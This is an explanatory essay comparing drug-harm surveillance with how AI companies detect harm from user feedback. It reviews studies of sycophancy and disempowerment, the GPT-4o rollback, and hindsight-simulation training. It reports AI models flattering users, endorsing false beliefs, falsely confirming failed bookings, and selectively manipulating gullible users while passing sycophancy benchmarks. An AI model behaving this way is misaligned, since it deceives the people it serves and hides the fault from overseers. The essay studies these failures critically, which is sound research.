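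As with the heart rhythm drugs in CAST, a single doctor would have struggled to notice the harm. At APPROVe's rates, a doctor with 50 similar patients would expect 0.75 events a year if they all took rofecoxib and 0.39 if none did. Doctors therefore had little reason to suspect the painkiller and report the events as possible side effects.

Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, found that the first report linking rofecoxib to an acute heart attack reached the World Health Organization's database in late 2003. The signal crossed the usual threshold in the last quarter of 2004, when the drug was already off the market. By 2010 there were 2,422 reports, and 93% of them described heart attacks that had happened before the withdrawal. Publicity had prompted people to report old cases. The search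 terms listed in the paper leave out plain "myocardial infarction", which has a separate code, so the researchers may have missed some earlier reports.

### Searching health records

In active surveillance, researchers search medical records for harms instead of waiting for reports. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of serious drug reactions go unreported. A doctor records a heart attack whether or not anyone suspects a drug. The records also show who took the drug and stayed well, which matters a great deal when the event is common.

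Patadia and colleagues also searched European health records covering about 30 million people. The records showed a signal linking rofecoxib to heart attacks by the third quarter of 2000, only months after patients in those databases began taking it. Users had heart attacks at 4.5 times the rate of non-users (interval 2.84 to 6.72). The ratio later fell to about 2.

The study probably exaggerates how early regulators could have acted. The screening method did not correct for differences between people who take arthritis drugs and those who don't, which may be why the first estimate was so much higher than the trials' results. The records would also have taken six months to a year to reach researchers. And the researchers knew which drug and which harm to look for, while a regulator in 2000 would have been screening thousands of combinations of drugs and harms. Some harmless drugs would have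 looked dangerous by chance.

The United States created a surveillance system called Sentinel in 2008, and by 2016 it held data on 178 million health plan members. But according to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, no national or regional system was regularly searching health records for unsuspected rises in common events on the scale at which regulators screen reports of suspected side effects.

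### Comparing people with themselves

One way to deal with differences between users and non-users is to compare each person with themselves at another time. The statistician Paddy Farrington developed the self-controlled case series for this purpose in the 1990s, originally to study vaccines. It uses only people who had the event being studied, and compares how many of their events happened during treatment with how many we would expect from the time they spent on it.

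Suppose that 120 people each had one heart attack during a year in which they took a drug for two months. If the drug made no difference, about a sixth of the heart attacks, or 20, should fall in those two months. If 40 do, the rate is 20 a month on the drug, compared with 8 a month for the other 80 heart attacks over the remaining ten months. The drug seems to multiply the rate by 20/8 = 2.5.

The mathematics shows why differences between people drop out. Let *λ* be someone's usual rate of heart attacks and *ρ* the number by which the drug multiplies it. If the person spends time *t*₁ on the drug and *t*₀ off it, and has one heart attack, the chance that it happened on the drug is

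*λρt*₁ / (*λρt*₁ + *λt*₀) = *ρt*₁ / (*ρt*₁ + *t*₀).

The usual rate *λ* cancels, so it doesn't matter that some people smoke or have weak hearts, provided these things stay the same throughout.

Factors that change over time can still bias the results. For example, people take painkillers when their arthritis flares up, and the flare itself may strain the heart. The basic method also assumes that the event doesn't affect later treatment, but a doctor may well stop a drug after a heart attack.

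Slow harms are the biggest problem for this method. If a man takes beta-carotene for five years and doctors find lung cancer two years after he stops, a simple analysis assigns the cancer to his time off the supplement. The method works best for harms that start soon after exposure and fade soon after it ends.

Moslemzadeh and colleagues used a related method, the case-crossover design, which compares the period just before an event with earlier periods in the same person's life. They studied about 3,200 British rofecoxib users who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure. Patients had taken the drug in 42% of the three-month periods just before the event and in 29% of the earlier periods, which gave an estimated 83% increase in risk. The method would have detected a significant increase within two years of the drug's launch. A more conventional comparison with other rofecoxib users found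 an increase of only 18% and took three years to detect a significant increase.

The case-crossover result is probably too high. Rofecoxib was new, so many patients had not yet started it during the earlier comparison periods, and use just before the event would have been higher even if the drug were harmless. This bias is likely to be worst in the first years, when more people were starting the drug, and the method seemed to detect the harm quickly because of its results from those years.

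### What therapy trials left out

Most of the harms that talking therapies might cause are common events too. Many people are depressed before they start therapy, and if one of them gets worse, the therapist can easily blame the illness. Health records may not help much either, since a person can become lonelier or fall out with a partner without telling a doctor.

In 2012 a British trial of a problem-solving therapy for people with personality disorder stopped recruiting. Its monitoring board had seen more overdoses, self-harm and suicide attempts among people who received the therapy, and the trial's supervisors could not rule out the therapy as the cause. Duggan, Parry and colleagues then looked for similar problems in 82 trials that the same public funder had supported since 1995 (*The recording of adverse events from psychological treatments in clinical trials*, 2014). None of the final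 reports from the 14 completed trials of psychological treatments mentioned an adverse event.

A trial report may mention no harms because none occurred, because nobody recorded them, or because the researchers recorded them but left them out. Some researchers decided in advance not to look. One trial's plan stated that "no adverse events or serious adverse events will be recorded". Others borrowed their definitions of adverse events from drug trials. Of the therapy trial plans that listed adverse events, 39% included birth defects, which matter for a drug like thalidomide but make little sense for counselling. Only a few listed self-harm or distress. Newer plans were more likely to mention adverse events.

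Duggan and colleagues define harm from therapy as a sustained deterioration that the therapy directly causes. They require it to be sustained because good therapy can be unpleasant for a while, as when a patient with OCD faces a feared situation without performing a ritual. Their definition also covers harm from a therapy that delays a better one. It is hard to apply to individuals because researchers usually can't tell whether the therapy or the illness made a person worse. They can avoid that judgment by recording every adverse event in the therapy and comparison groups and comparing the totals.

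Finding harms also requires asking patients about them directly. In a trial of family therapy for teenagers who used drugs, participants volunteered only 30% of adverse events to research assistants, but structured interviews raised the share reported to 70%. Patients often hide negative reactions from their therapists, and even experienced therapists rarely notice.

Average scores can also hide harm. If 70 of 100 patients improve by five points on a scale, 20 stay the same and 10 worsen by ten points, the average improvement is 2.5 points. Duggan and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report how many people deteriorated in each group.

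### What trials should report

CONSORT is a widely used checklist of what researchers should include when they publish a randomised trial. According to *Reporting of harms data in RCTs*, its 2001 version had only one item about harms, and an extension in 2004 added more detailed advice. The current extension, CONSORT Harms 2022, asks researchers to treat harms much as they treat benefits. They should:

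- state their aims or hypotheses about harms as well as benefits
- define the harms they planned to measure, and say how and when they measured them
- explain how they identified harms they had not planned for
- say whether the people assessing harms knew who had received the treatment
- include harms in the abstract, which is the only part many people read.

Recent reviews suggest that most published trials fall well short of this. *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy* checked eight trials of therapy combined with the drug MDMA. The median trial met 50% of the applicable items, and none reached the 70% that the reviewers considered adequate. Only three fully defined both their benefit and harm outcomes in advance. All but one of the trials came out in 2021 or earlier, so these scores mainly show how far older practice was from the new standard and are weak evidence of whether researchers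 now follow it.

Trials of cosmetic surgery, like trials of therapy, can report harms poorly. *Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty* examined 58 trials of cosmetic nose surgery, where avoiding harm is especially important because patients are usually healthy. Only 11 trials adequately stated their aims for both benefits and harms, and only 10 had an abstract that adequately covered both.

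## Do users approve of AI responses that may harm them?

The thumbs-down button under each response is an AI company's closest equivalent to a doctor's report of a suspected drug reaction. Both depend on someone noticing that something went wrong. If users like the responses that harm them, they will press thumbs-up, and the company may train its next model to produce more such responses.

### How often AI models take the user's side

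Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 AI models approved of what users had done or planned to do. They call excessive approval of this kind social sycophancy. It can occur even when a model contradicts the user, such as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers "You did what's right for you".

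The paper's best-known finding is that AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. A table in the preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives the rates for about 3,000 requests for personal advice. People approved of the writer's actions 39% of the time. The models approved between 77% and 94% of the time, and their average of 87% was more than twice the human rate.

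These percentages leave out most of the responses, because the researchers counted only those that explicitly approved or disapproved. Human checkers could not agree on the subtler ones. This excluded 57% to 86% of each model's responses and 69% of people's. When all responses are counted, about 25% of the models' responses explicitly approved, compared with 12% of people's, and only about 3% explicitly disapproved, compared with 19% of people's. The models' responses still approved about twice as often as people's, but they differed more in how rarely they disapproved.

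The human answers came from professional columnists and top-rated Reddit comments, which are probably blunter than a friend's answer would be. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may differ for current models.

Two further tests used cases where approval is harder to defend. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers decide who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in all of them, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The researchers also collected 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. On average across models, 47% of the responses that took a clear position approved of the action, ranging from 22% for a Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek.

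The models often approved of users' behaviour in measured language. Stanford (2026) describes a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that this behaviour, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

### What agreement does to people in a dispute

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans, after registering their planned analyses. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute that Reddit readers had judged against them, and read a reply that either took their side or blamed them. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, one instructed to treat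 the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

The table shows how much higher or lower people scored with the agreeing AI than with the disapproving one. The scales went up to 7, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
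| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Rating of the response's quality | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Trust in its ability | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | +0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
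| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

In the live chats, people who talked to the agreeing model rated how right they were at about 5.2 out of 7, compared with about 4.2 in the other group. They were less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour, but they trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. The effects appeared in all three experiments and remained after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes.

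Telling people they are reading AI advice may not protect them. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. Participants trusted the reply less when they were told it came from an AI, but it influenced their judgment of the dispute about as much. People also seemed to have trouble recognising flattery. In the preprint's analysis of written comments on the live chats, 7% of comments about the agreeing model called it objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of comments about the disapproving model.

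The biggest weakness of the experiments is that they had no group that went without advice, so they can't test Cheng and colleagues' suggestion that flattery presented as neutral advice may leave people worse off than if they had not asked. If people in the live chats would have rated themselves at 5 without any AI, then the agreeing model barely changed their minds, and most of the difference came from the other model's criticism of their behavior. The researchers considered a neutral version, but found that people often took neutral replies as approval. They also checked that GPT-4o and GPT-5, without special instructions, gave approving replies at rates much closer to the agreeing version's, so that version resembled real products far more than the disapproving one did.

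It is also unclear whether being less willing to apologise was a bad result. The researchers chose kinds of conflict in which either person could reasonably claim to be right, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Participants also answered the questionnaire straight after the conversation, so it could not show whether they eventually apologised. Finding that out requires following people for longer, as one three-week trial of AI advice did.

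### One week of conversations with Claude

A study of real conversations can show how often such problems arise outside an experiment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI system, from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models grade the conversations and summarise the patterns.

The paper describes a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation could lead to one of these results. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that their colleagues are spying on them, decide for the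 user whether a partner is abusive, or write every message in a courtship for the user to copy.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, the 0.076% rate would still mean 76,000 a day. When moderate cases are included, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

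Rates as low as 0.076% are sensitive to grading errors. The AI grader came within one level of a human's rating more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, and a "moderate" rating counted as close enough to "severe". If the grader wrongly marked just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. An initial filter also discarded roughly a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, which would make the measured rate too low. Sharma and colleagues warn readers not to treat their rates as precise.

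A more basic objection is that a conversation with the potential to cause harm may not cause any. The researchers looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted people they believed were conspiring against them. Others had sent messages that Claude wrote and regretted it immediately.

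These figures probably miss many cases, since someone who regrets a message may never tell Claude. But they can also exaggerate Claude's effect. Someone convinced that the neighbours are watching them might have confronted the neighbours anyway, and the study had no control group to show how often that happens. The study is therefore good evidence that Claude sometimes endorsed dangerous beliefs, but much weaker evidence of how many people ended up worse off because of it.

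### What users thought of these conversations

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation. This was true of all three kinds of disempowerment potential and was consistent across subjects, so the difference does not arise only because people rate relationship advice more generously than computer code.

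When the potential harm seemed to have occurred, ratings depended on the type of harm. Approval was well below average when users had acted against their own values, often by sending a message that Claude had drafted. The researchers' summary of such cases includes the phrase "I should have listened to my own intuition". When users had instead adopted false beliefs, approval stayed above average, because most of them still held the belief and had no reason to complain.

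Part of this split follows from how the researchers identified the cases. They often recognised distorted actions from expressions of regret, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to press thumbs-up. They recognised some false beliefs from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which tend to come from satisfied users. We therefore cannot infer from the split how people in general react to being harmed. However, conversations in which someone gratefully adopted a false belief often counted as successes in the company's feedback data.

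Another objection is that users choose whether to rate a conversation, and those who do may be unusual. For example, if half the people who get a certain kind of advice like it, but 4% of the satisfied people rate it and only 2% of the dissatisfied ones do, two-thirds of the ratings will be thumbs-ups. If rating habits differ between ordinary and risky conversations, approval rates could differ even if users liked both equally. A change in who gives ratings could also help explain why the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during 2025, particularly from about June. The researchers could not tell whether Claude, its users or the people giving ratings had changed.

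In Cheng's experiments, the researchers asked every participant for a rating, and the AI that agreed with participants still scored higher, so the result doesn't depend on who chose to leave a rating. Whether raters are typical also matters less for training, because a company can train only on the ratings it receives. A small group of enthusiastic raters could therefore influence a model that everyone uses.

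Outside researchers would have difficulty checking these findings because they don't have the conversations, although the grading instructions are public. The paper's first two authors work at Anthropic, which acknowledges that AI companies often choose the questions their published analyses address. Anthropic has run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude usage.

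### Does the preference model pass it on?

Users' approval affects a model's behaviour only if training rewards the responses they approved of. Sharma and colleagues tested one step in that process by checking whether a preference model favoured disempowering responses. Anthropic had trained the preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses.

An AI model wrote 3,600 conversations designed to elicit disempowering responses from Claude, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to succeed. They generated 32 responses to each, and a grading model labelled every response as disempowering or not. They then used best-of-*N* sampling, which takes *N* responses and keeps the one that a preference model scores highest. The preference model has no influence when *N* is 1, and its influence grows as *N* increases.

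Suppose that half of the possible responses are disempowering. A preference model that always avoided them would keep one only if all *N* were disempowering, which has a probability of

(1/2)^*N*,

or about 6% when *N* is 4. A preference model that always sought them out would keep one 94% of the time. If it had no leaning either way, the rate would stay at 50% whatever the value of *N*.

The real preference model behaved much like the last of these. The share of disempowering responses did not change substantially as *N* increased. The model did not strongly favour such responses, as the thumbs-up data might suggest it would, or screen them out.

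This test is limited. The researchers found that their grading model sometimes labelled very similar responses differently. Random errors of that kind would make any preference model look more neutral than it is. They also chose artificial conversations meant to cause trouble, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary use.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. The update, which reached all ChatGPT users on 25 April 2025, flattered people excessively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

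OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which measure things such as whether a response is correct, safe and well liked. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

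Before the launch, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which compare a small number of users on the new version with users on the old one. These tests measured thumbs-ups, choices between pairs of responses, and how much people used ChatGPT. The results suggested that people liked the update.

An A/B test normally assigns users at random, so it has the kind of control group that doctors lacked before CAST. The weakness was that OpenAI measured approval and use, which were surrogates for whether people were better off. A larger test with the same measures would probably have produced the same misleading result, with more statistical confidence.

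Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched the update because users liked it. It later called this decision "the wrong call". Although OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, its release process had no specific test for it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for OpenAI to release a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones the company wanted.

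OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But according to The Decoder's summary of the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, and managers released it anyway because users in the A/B tests came back more often.

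By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder notes that this earlier version was also somewhat sycophantic.

OpenAI reversed the update quickly, but a milder form of the same fault might have stayed in place for months. The update's flattery was so absurd that it caused a public backlash, while participants in Cheng's live chats called an agreeing model objective about as often as a disapproving one. The episode is evidence that user approval can hide a fault, but OpenAI's account includes no measurement of whether the update left anyone worse off, so we don't know how much damage it did.

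OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes to let volunteers try a model before launch. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help only if later ratings catch what immediate ones miss. Both statements came out within days of the rollback, so they describe plans and contain no evidence that the new tests worked.

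Some users missed GPT-4o's friendliness after OpenAI moved to GPT-5. According to The Decoder, the company responded in October 2025 by giving GPT-5 a warmer tone.

### Can people reasonably want this?

Those users may have known what they wanted. Someone who has spent all day looking after a sick parent may want encouragement in the evening, and may be happy to let an AI system word a difficult email. On this view, researchers patronise users when they classify such requests as a risk and treat users' approval as a sign of a problem.

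Sharma and colleagues accept part of this objection. They write that the high ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer to others, and they do not consider deference harmful in itself. One of their examples is a doctor, who knows more than the patient and controls access to treatment, which creates the potential for disempowerment. But a doctor who acts in the patient's interests does not disempower anyone. They also point out that doctors receive extensive ethical training because medical institutions recognise this risk.

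The objection applies most strongly to how the study graded responses. The preference-model test counted a direct answer as disempowering when someone had asked the AI to make a value judgment for them, but it did not count a refusal or a response that turned the question back to the user's own values. Someone who asks whether to forgive a brother may feel that they got no help if they are told to reflect on what forgiveness means to them. Some of the extra thumbs-ups in the Claude data could have come from people who asked for an opinion and got a useful one.

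The argument from autonomy is much weaker for false beliefs. People who ask whether their colleagues are spying on them presumably want to know the truth, and an AI system does not respect their autonomy by confirming whatever they already suspect. The argument from deference also applies poorly to sycophancy. Patients defer to a doctor because the doctor may know something they don't, but a sycophantic model mostly repeats the user's own opinion more confidently. Cheng and colleagues found that the agreeing model was less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or consider their perspective.

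Researchers could test the objection by telling people how often a model sides with its users, then letting them choose between that model and a more candid one. Cheng's participants did not have this choice, because each used only one model and learned about the manipulation afterwards. If well-informed people still chose the agreeing model, it would be harder to argue that their approval was a mistake. But their choice would also affect a friend or relative waiting for an apology, who would have had no say in it.

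## Do ratings given later catch what immediate ratings miss?

Someone who gives an AI's response a thumbs-up and then decides not to apologise to a friend may regret that decision a month later, when the friend still hasn't called. An AI company could learn something from a rating collected then that it didn't learn from the original thumbs-up. Researchers have begun to test this idea, mostly with simulated users or over short periods.

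### The forecast inside a rating

People who rate advice before acting on it have to guess how it will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that the advice can distort that guess. If a chatbot tells a shopper that a television has everything they need, the shopper will expect to enjoy it and rate the chatbot highly, whether or not the claim is true. Training on such ratings rewards a chatbot for raising expectations as well as for giving good advice. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about models that reason in steps, since people judge an unfinished attempt by guessing where it will lead.

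Liang and colleagues distinguish between two ways of valuing a response. Foresight value is how well the person expects things to turn out, given what they believe after the conversation. Hindsight value is how well things turn out on average according to a simulator that has not read the conversation. Let *s* stand for the relevant facts, such as whether the television has the feature, and *z* for the person's state of mind after the conversation. *U*(*s*, *z*) is how well things go for them, which depends on *z* because their beliefs affect what they do next. In simplified form:

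foresight value = Σ *b*(*s* | *z*) × *U*(*s*, *z*)

hindsight value = Σ *P*(*s* | *w*) × *U*(*s*, *z*)

Both sums run over all the possible facts and differ only in their probabilities. The first line uses the person's beliefs, *b*, which the chatbot can influence. The second uses probabilities from the simulator, *P*, which are based on its own information, *w*.

In an invented example, a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and the shop's data don't include the resolution of the cheapest one. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it has 8K. Buying it is worth 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot claims that it has 8K, and the shopper is 95% sure and buys it, the foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, but the hindsight value is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. If the chatbot admits that it doesn't know, the shopper buys nothing and both values are 0.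 The false claim therefore scores higher than the honest answer in an immediate rating, but lower in hindsight.

### Why a rough simulation can be enough

Ideally, developers would let people experience the consequences of a response before asking them to rate it, but that is slow and sometimes dangerous. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) instead uses a language model to predict what the person will do and what will happen as a result. A human or AI evaluator sees this simulated outcome before judging the response, and developers train the chatbot on that judgment.

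The simulator can help even when its estimate is wrong. If it estimates the chance of 8K at 40% instead of 30%, the false claim has a hindsight value of −0.20 and still scores lower than the honest answer. The chatbot also gains nothing by making the shopper 99% sure instead of 95%, because the shopper's confidence no longer affects the predicted quality of the television.

However, a large enough error in the simulator's estimate can bring the problem back. If the simulator puts the chance at 60%, the false claim has a value of 0.20, more than the honest answer, because it persuades the shopper to make a purchase whose value the simulator overestimates. Hindsight simulation removes the reward for inflating expectations, but it can still reward misleading people into choices that the simulator wrongly rates as best.

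Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight becomes more accurate as it covers more time. Suppose it covers *N* steps, each step counts *γ* times as much as the one before, and *R* is the gap between the best and worst possible result of a single step. When an evaluator compares two chatbots, leaving out everything after those steps causes an error of at most

*γ*^(*N*+1) × *R* / (1 − *γ*).

Thirty steps of hindsight reduce this maximum error by 96% if *γ* is 0.9, but by only 26% if *γ* is 0.99. The guarantee is therefore weakest for people who care almost as much about the distant future as about the present, and these people have the most to lose from delayed harm.

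### The shopping experiment

To test the method, the researchers built an artificial shop. In each round a customer needed a particular feature and chose among three products of one kind, such as televisions or dishwashers. The chatbot had a table of prices and eight features per product, with some entries left unspecified. The customer could not see the features and had to ask. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and judged which of two shops had given better service. The researchers scored each customer's true utility as follows:

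- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product without the required feature
- for a suitable product, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

In one example, the customer needed 8K resolution. Two televisions had it, at $1,438 and $1,860, so buying the cheaper one would score 1 and buying the other would score 1,438/1,860 = 0.77. A third cost $1,010, but the chatbot's table did not give its resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings called the third the cheapest television with 8K, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the one at $1,438.

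Satisfaction rose during ordinary RLHF training while true utility fell. One chatbot's average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average utility fell to −0.71, lower than if they had bought nothing. Since only unsuitable purchases score below zero, at least 71% of customers must have bought a product without the feature they needed.

Hindsight simulation raised utility to 0.18, which is better than buying nothing but far below the maximum of 1. When the researchers replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own, much smaller model, utility still reached 0.12. That supports their claim that a rough simulation can be enough, at least in a shop this simple. Chatbots that recommended restaurants and online courses showed the same pattern.

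Liang and colleagues then tested two of the chatbots on 200 people, randomly assigning each person to one. Participants received a shopping requirement, asked questions from a menu, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating. Buyers also chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

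| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' immediate ratings were almost the same, but their second ratings differed by more than a point.

This is good evidence that people change their ratings when someone shows them a bad outcome, but not that they would have discovered the outcome themselves. The session took about five minutes, the purchases were imaginary, and the researchers told buyers whether the product was suitable. The chatbots had 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and a more capable model might mislead people in ways that are harder to check.

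The training also depended on simulated customers behaving like real ones. In a separate test, the simulated customer preferred the same shop as most human participants in all ten scenarios. But this is weak evidence, because a simulator that differed from the majority a quarter of the time would have about a 6% chance of a perfect score.

### Training on thumbs-ups

In an earlier study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, a user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. These users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure. After a few rounds of training, the chatbot was telling users that their bookings had gone through.

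In another task, users asked a therapy chatbot about things such as taking drugs or stealing. The researchers made 2% of the users give good ratings for harmful encouragement, and wrote descriptions suggesting that those users were gullible or depended on the chatbot. Training produced a model that encouraged harmful behavior in those users and gave appropriate answers to everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training.

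Williams and colleagues also tried using a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot began to talk users out of booking, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. Later ratings would probably catch a false confirmation, because the traveller finds out at the airport that they have no ticket. They would probably miss the discouragement, because a user who stayed at home may believe that the chatbot gave sensible advice.

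The experiments involved no real people, and the researchers designed the simulated users who rewarded bad behaviour. The results show what training on such feedback can do, but not how many real people would give it.

Less than six months later, OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update. If that model had misled only a small group of dependent users, as in the therapy experiment, there might have been no public outcry. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, not just whether users liked an answer in the moment.

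Some newer training methods also use hindsight, but only within the conversation, so they miss problems that the user discovers after closing the chat. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), for example, describes a method that uses the user's next message as evidence about the previous response. If someone asks for a yes or no, gets a paragraph and complains, the model can learn from the complaint.

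### Asking real users two days later

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE to collect later ratings from people in their everyday lives. It detects when someone asks ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about one of nine topics, including travel, shopping and homework, and prompts them for a rating straight away. It then monitors their Gmail for a message on the same topic with similar wording. When one arrives, such as a hotel confirmation, BITE shows the earlier conversation and prompts the user to rate it again.

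Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which received both an immediate and a later rating, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings fell in 32 of those 71 conversations and rose in 8. Accuracy ratings fell in 20 and rose in 3. Relevance ratings changed most often, in 54 conversations, but a third of those changes were increases.

In interviews, some participants said they had changed their minds after trying the advice, and others after checking the answer elsewhere. One followed a chatbot's recipe, found parts of it confusing, turned to YouTube for help and was disappointed with the meal, although that conversation was not one of those rated. Another confidently emailed coworkers about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, and a colleague replied that the policy no longer existed. Checking could also raise a rating, as it did for a student who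 read several research papers and decided that the chatbot had been more accurate than it first seemed.

A study this small can show that the method works, but it can't show much about how often people change their minds. Only the fall in trust was statistically significant (*p* = 0.045), and with five kinds of rating tested, one false positive would not be surprising. The effective sample is also much smaller than 71 conversations. All 29 changes in clarity ratings were downward, yet the *p*-value was 0.068. A standard approximation gives exactly that value when four people's ratings all move in the same direction, so the researchers probably compared participants' averages. This is sensible because one person's ratings tend to be similar, but it means the result for trust depends on at most eight people.

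The direction of the changes is also hard to interpret. Someone who gives full marks at first can only revise downwards. Repeated surveys about AI may also make people more critical, as one participant said they had. Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not measure whether the advice worked, and they acknowledge that some changes may reflect hindsight bias, the feeling afterwards that a problem was obvious all along. A larger study could ask some users for a second rating at a random time, with no related event, to separate the effect of experience from that of being asked twice.

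### Asking people to think further ahead

An easier approach is to ask for an immediate rating but tell people to consider the long run. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) describes an experiment in which people compared ordinary answers to personal questions with answers from models trained to act less like an oracle. Without special instructions, participants chose the less oracular answer 46% of the time. Those asked to judge with self-discovery in mind chose it 53% of the time, a small shift but enough to change which answer the majority preferred.

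*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) similarly asked participants to rank six pieces of advice by what the person would most want to hear now and by what would help most in the longer run. The paper notes that the second ranking is a judgment made during the study, not an observed outcome. In Liang's terms, both experiments still measure foresight value. They may stop people from thinking only about comfort, but they can't correct a false belief about what the advice will do.

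### What regret cannot measure

Even a rating given after the outcome involves a guess. People regret following advice only if they believe something else would have turned out better, and bad advice can distort that belief as easily as it can distort a prediction of the outcome.

This happened in Liang's own shop. A customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, one for $770 and one for $950. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 model and called it the only suitable choice. The customer bought it and, on checking, would have found the adjustable racks and had no reason to complain. The purchase scored 770/950 = 0.81 by the researchers' formula, but the customer had no way of knowing that a suitable model was available for $180 less.

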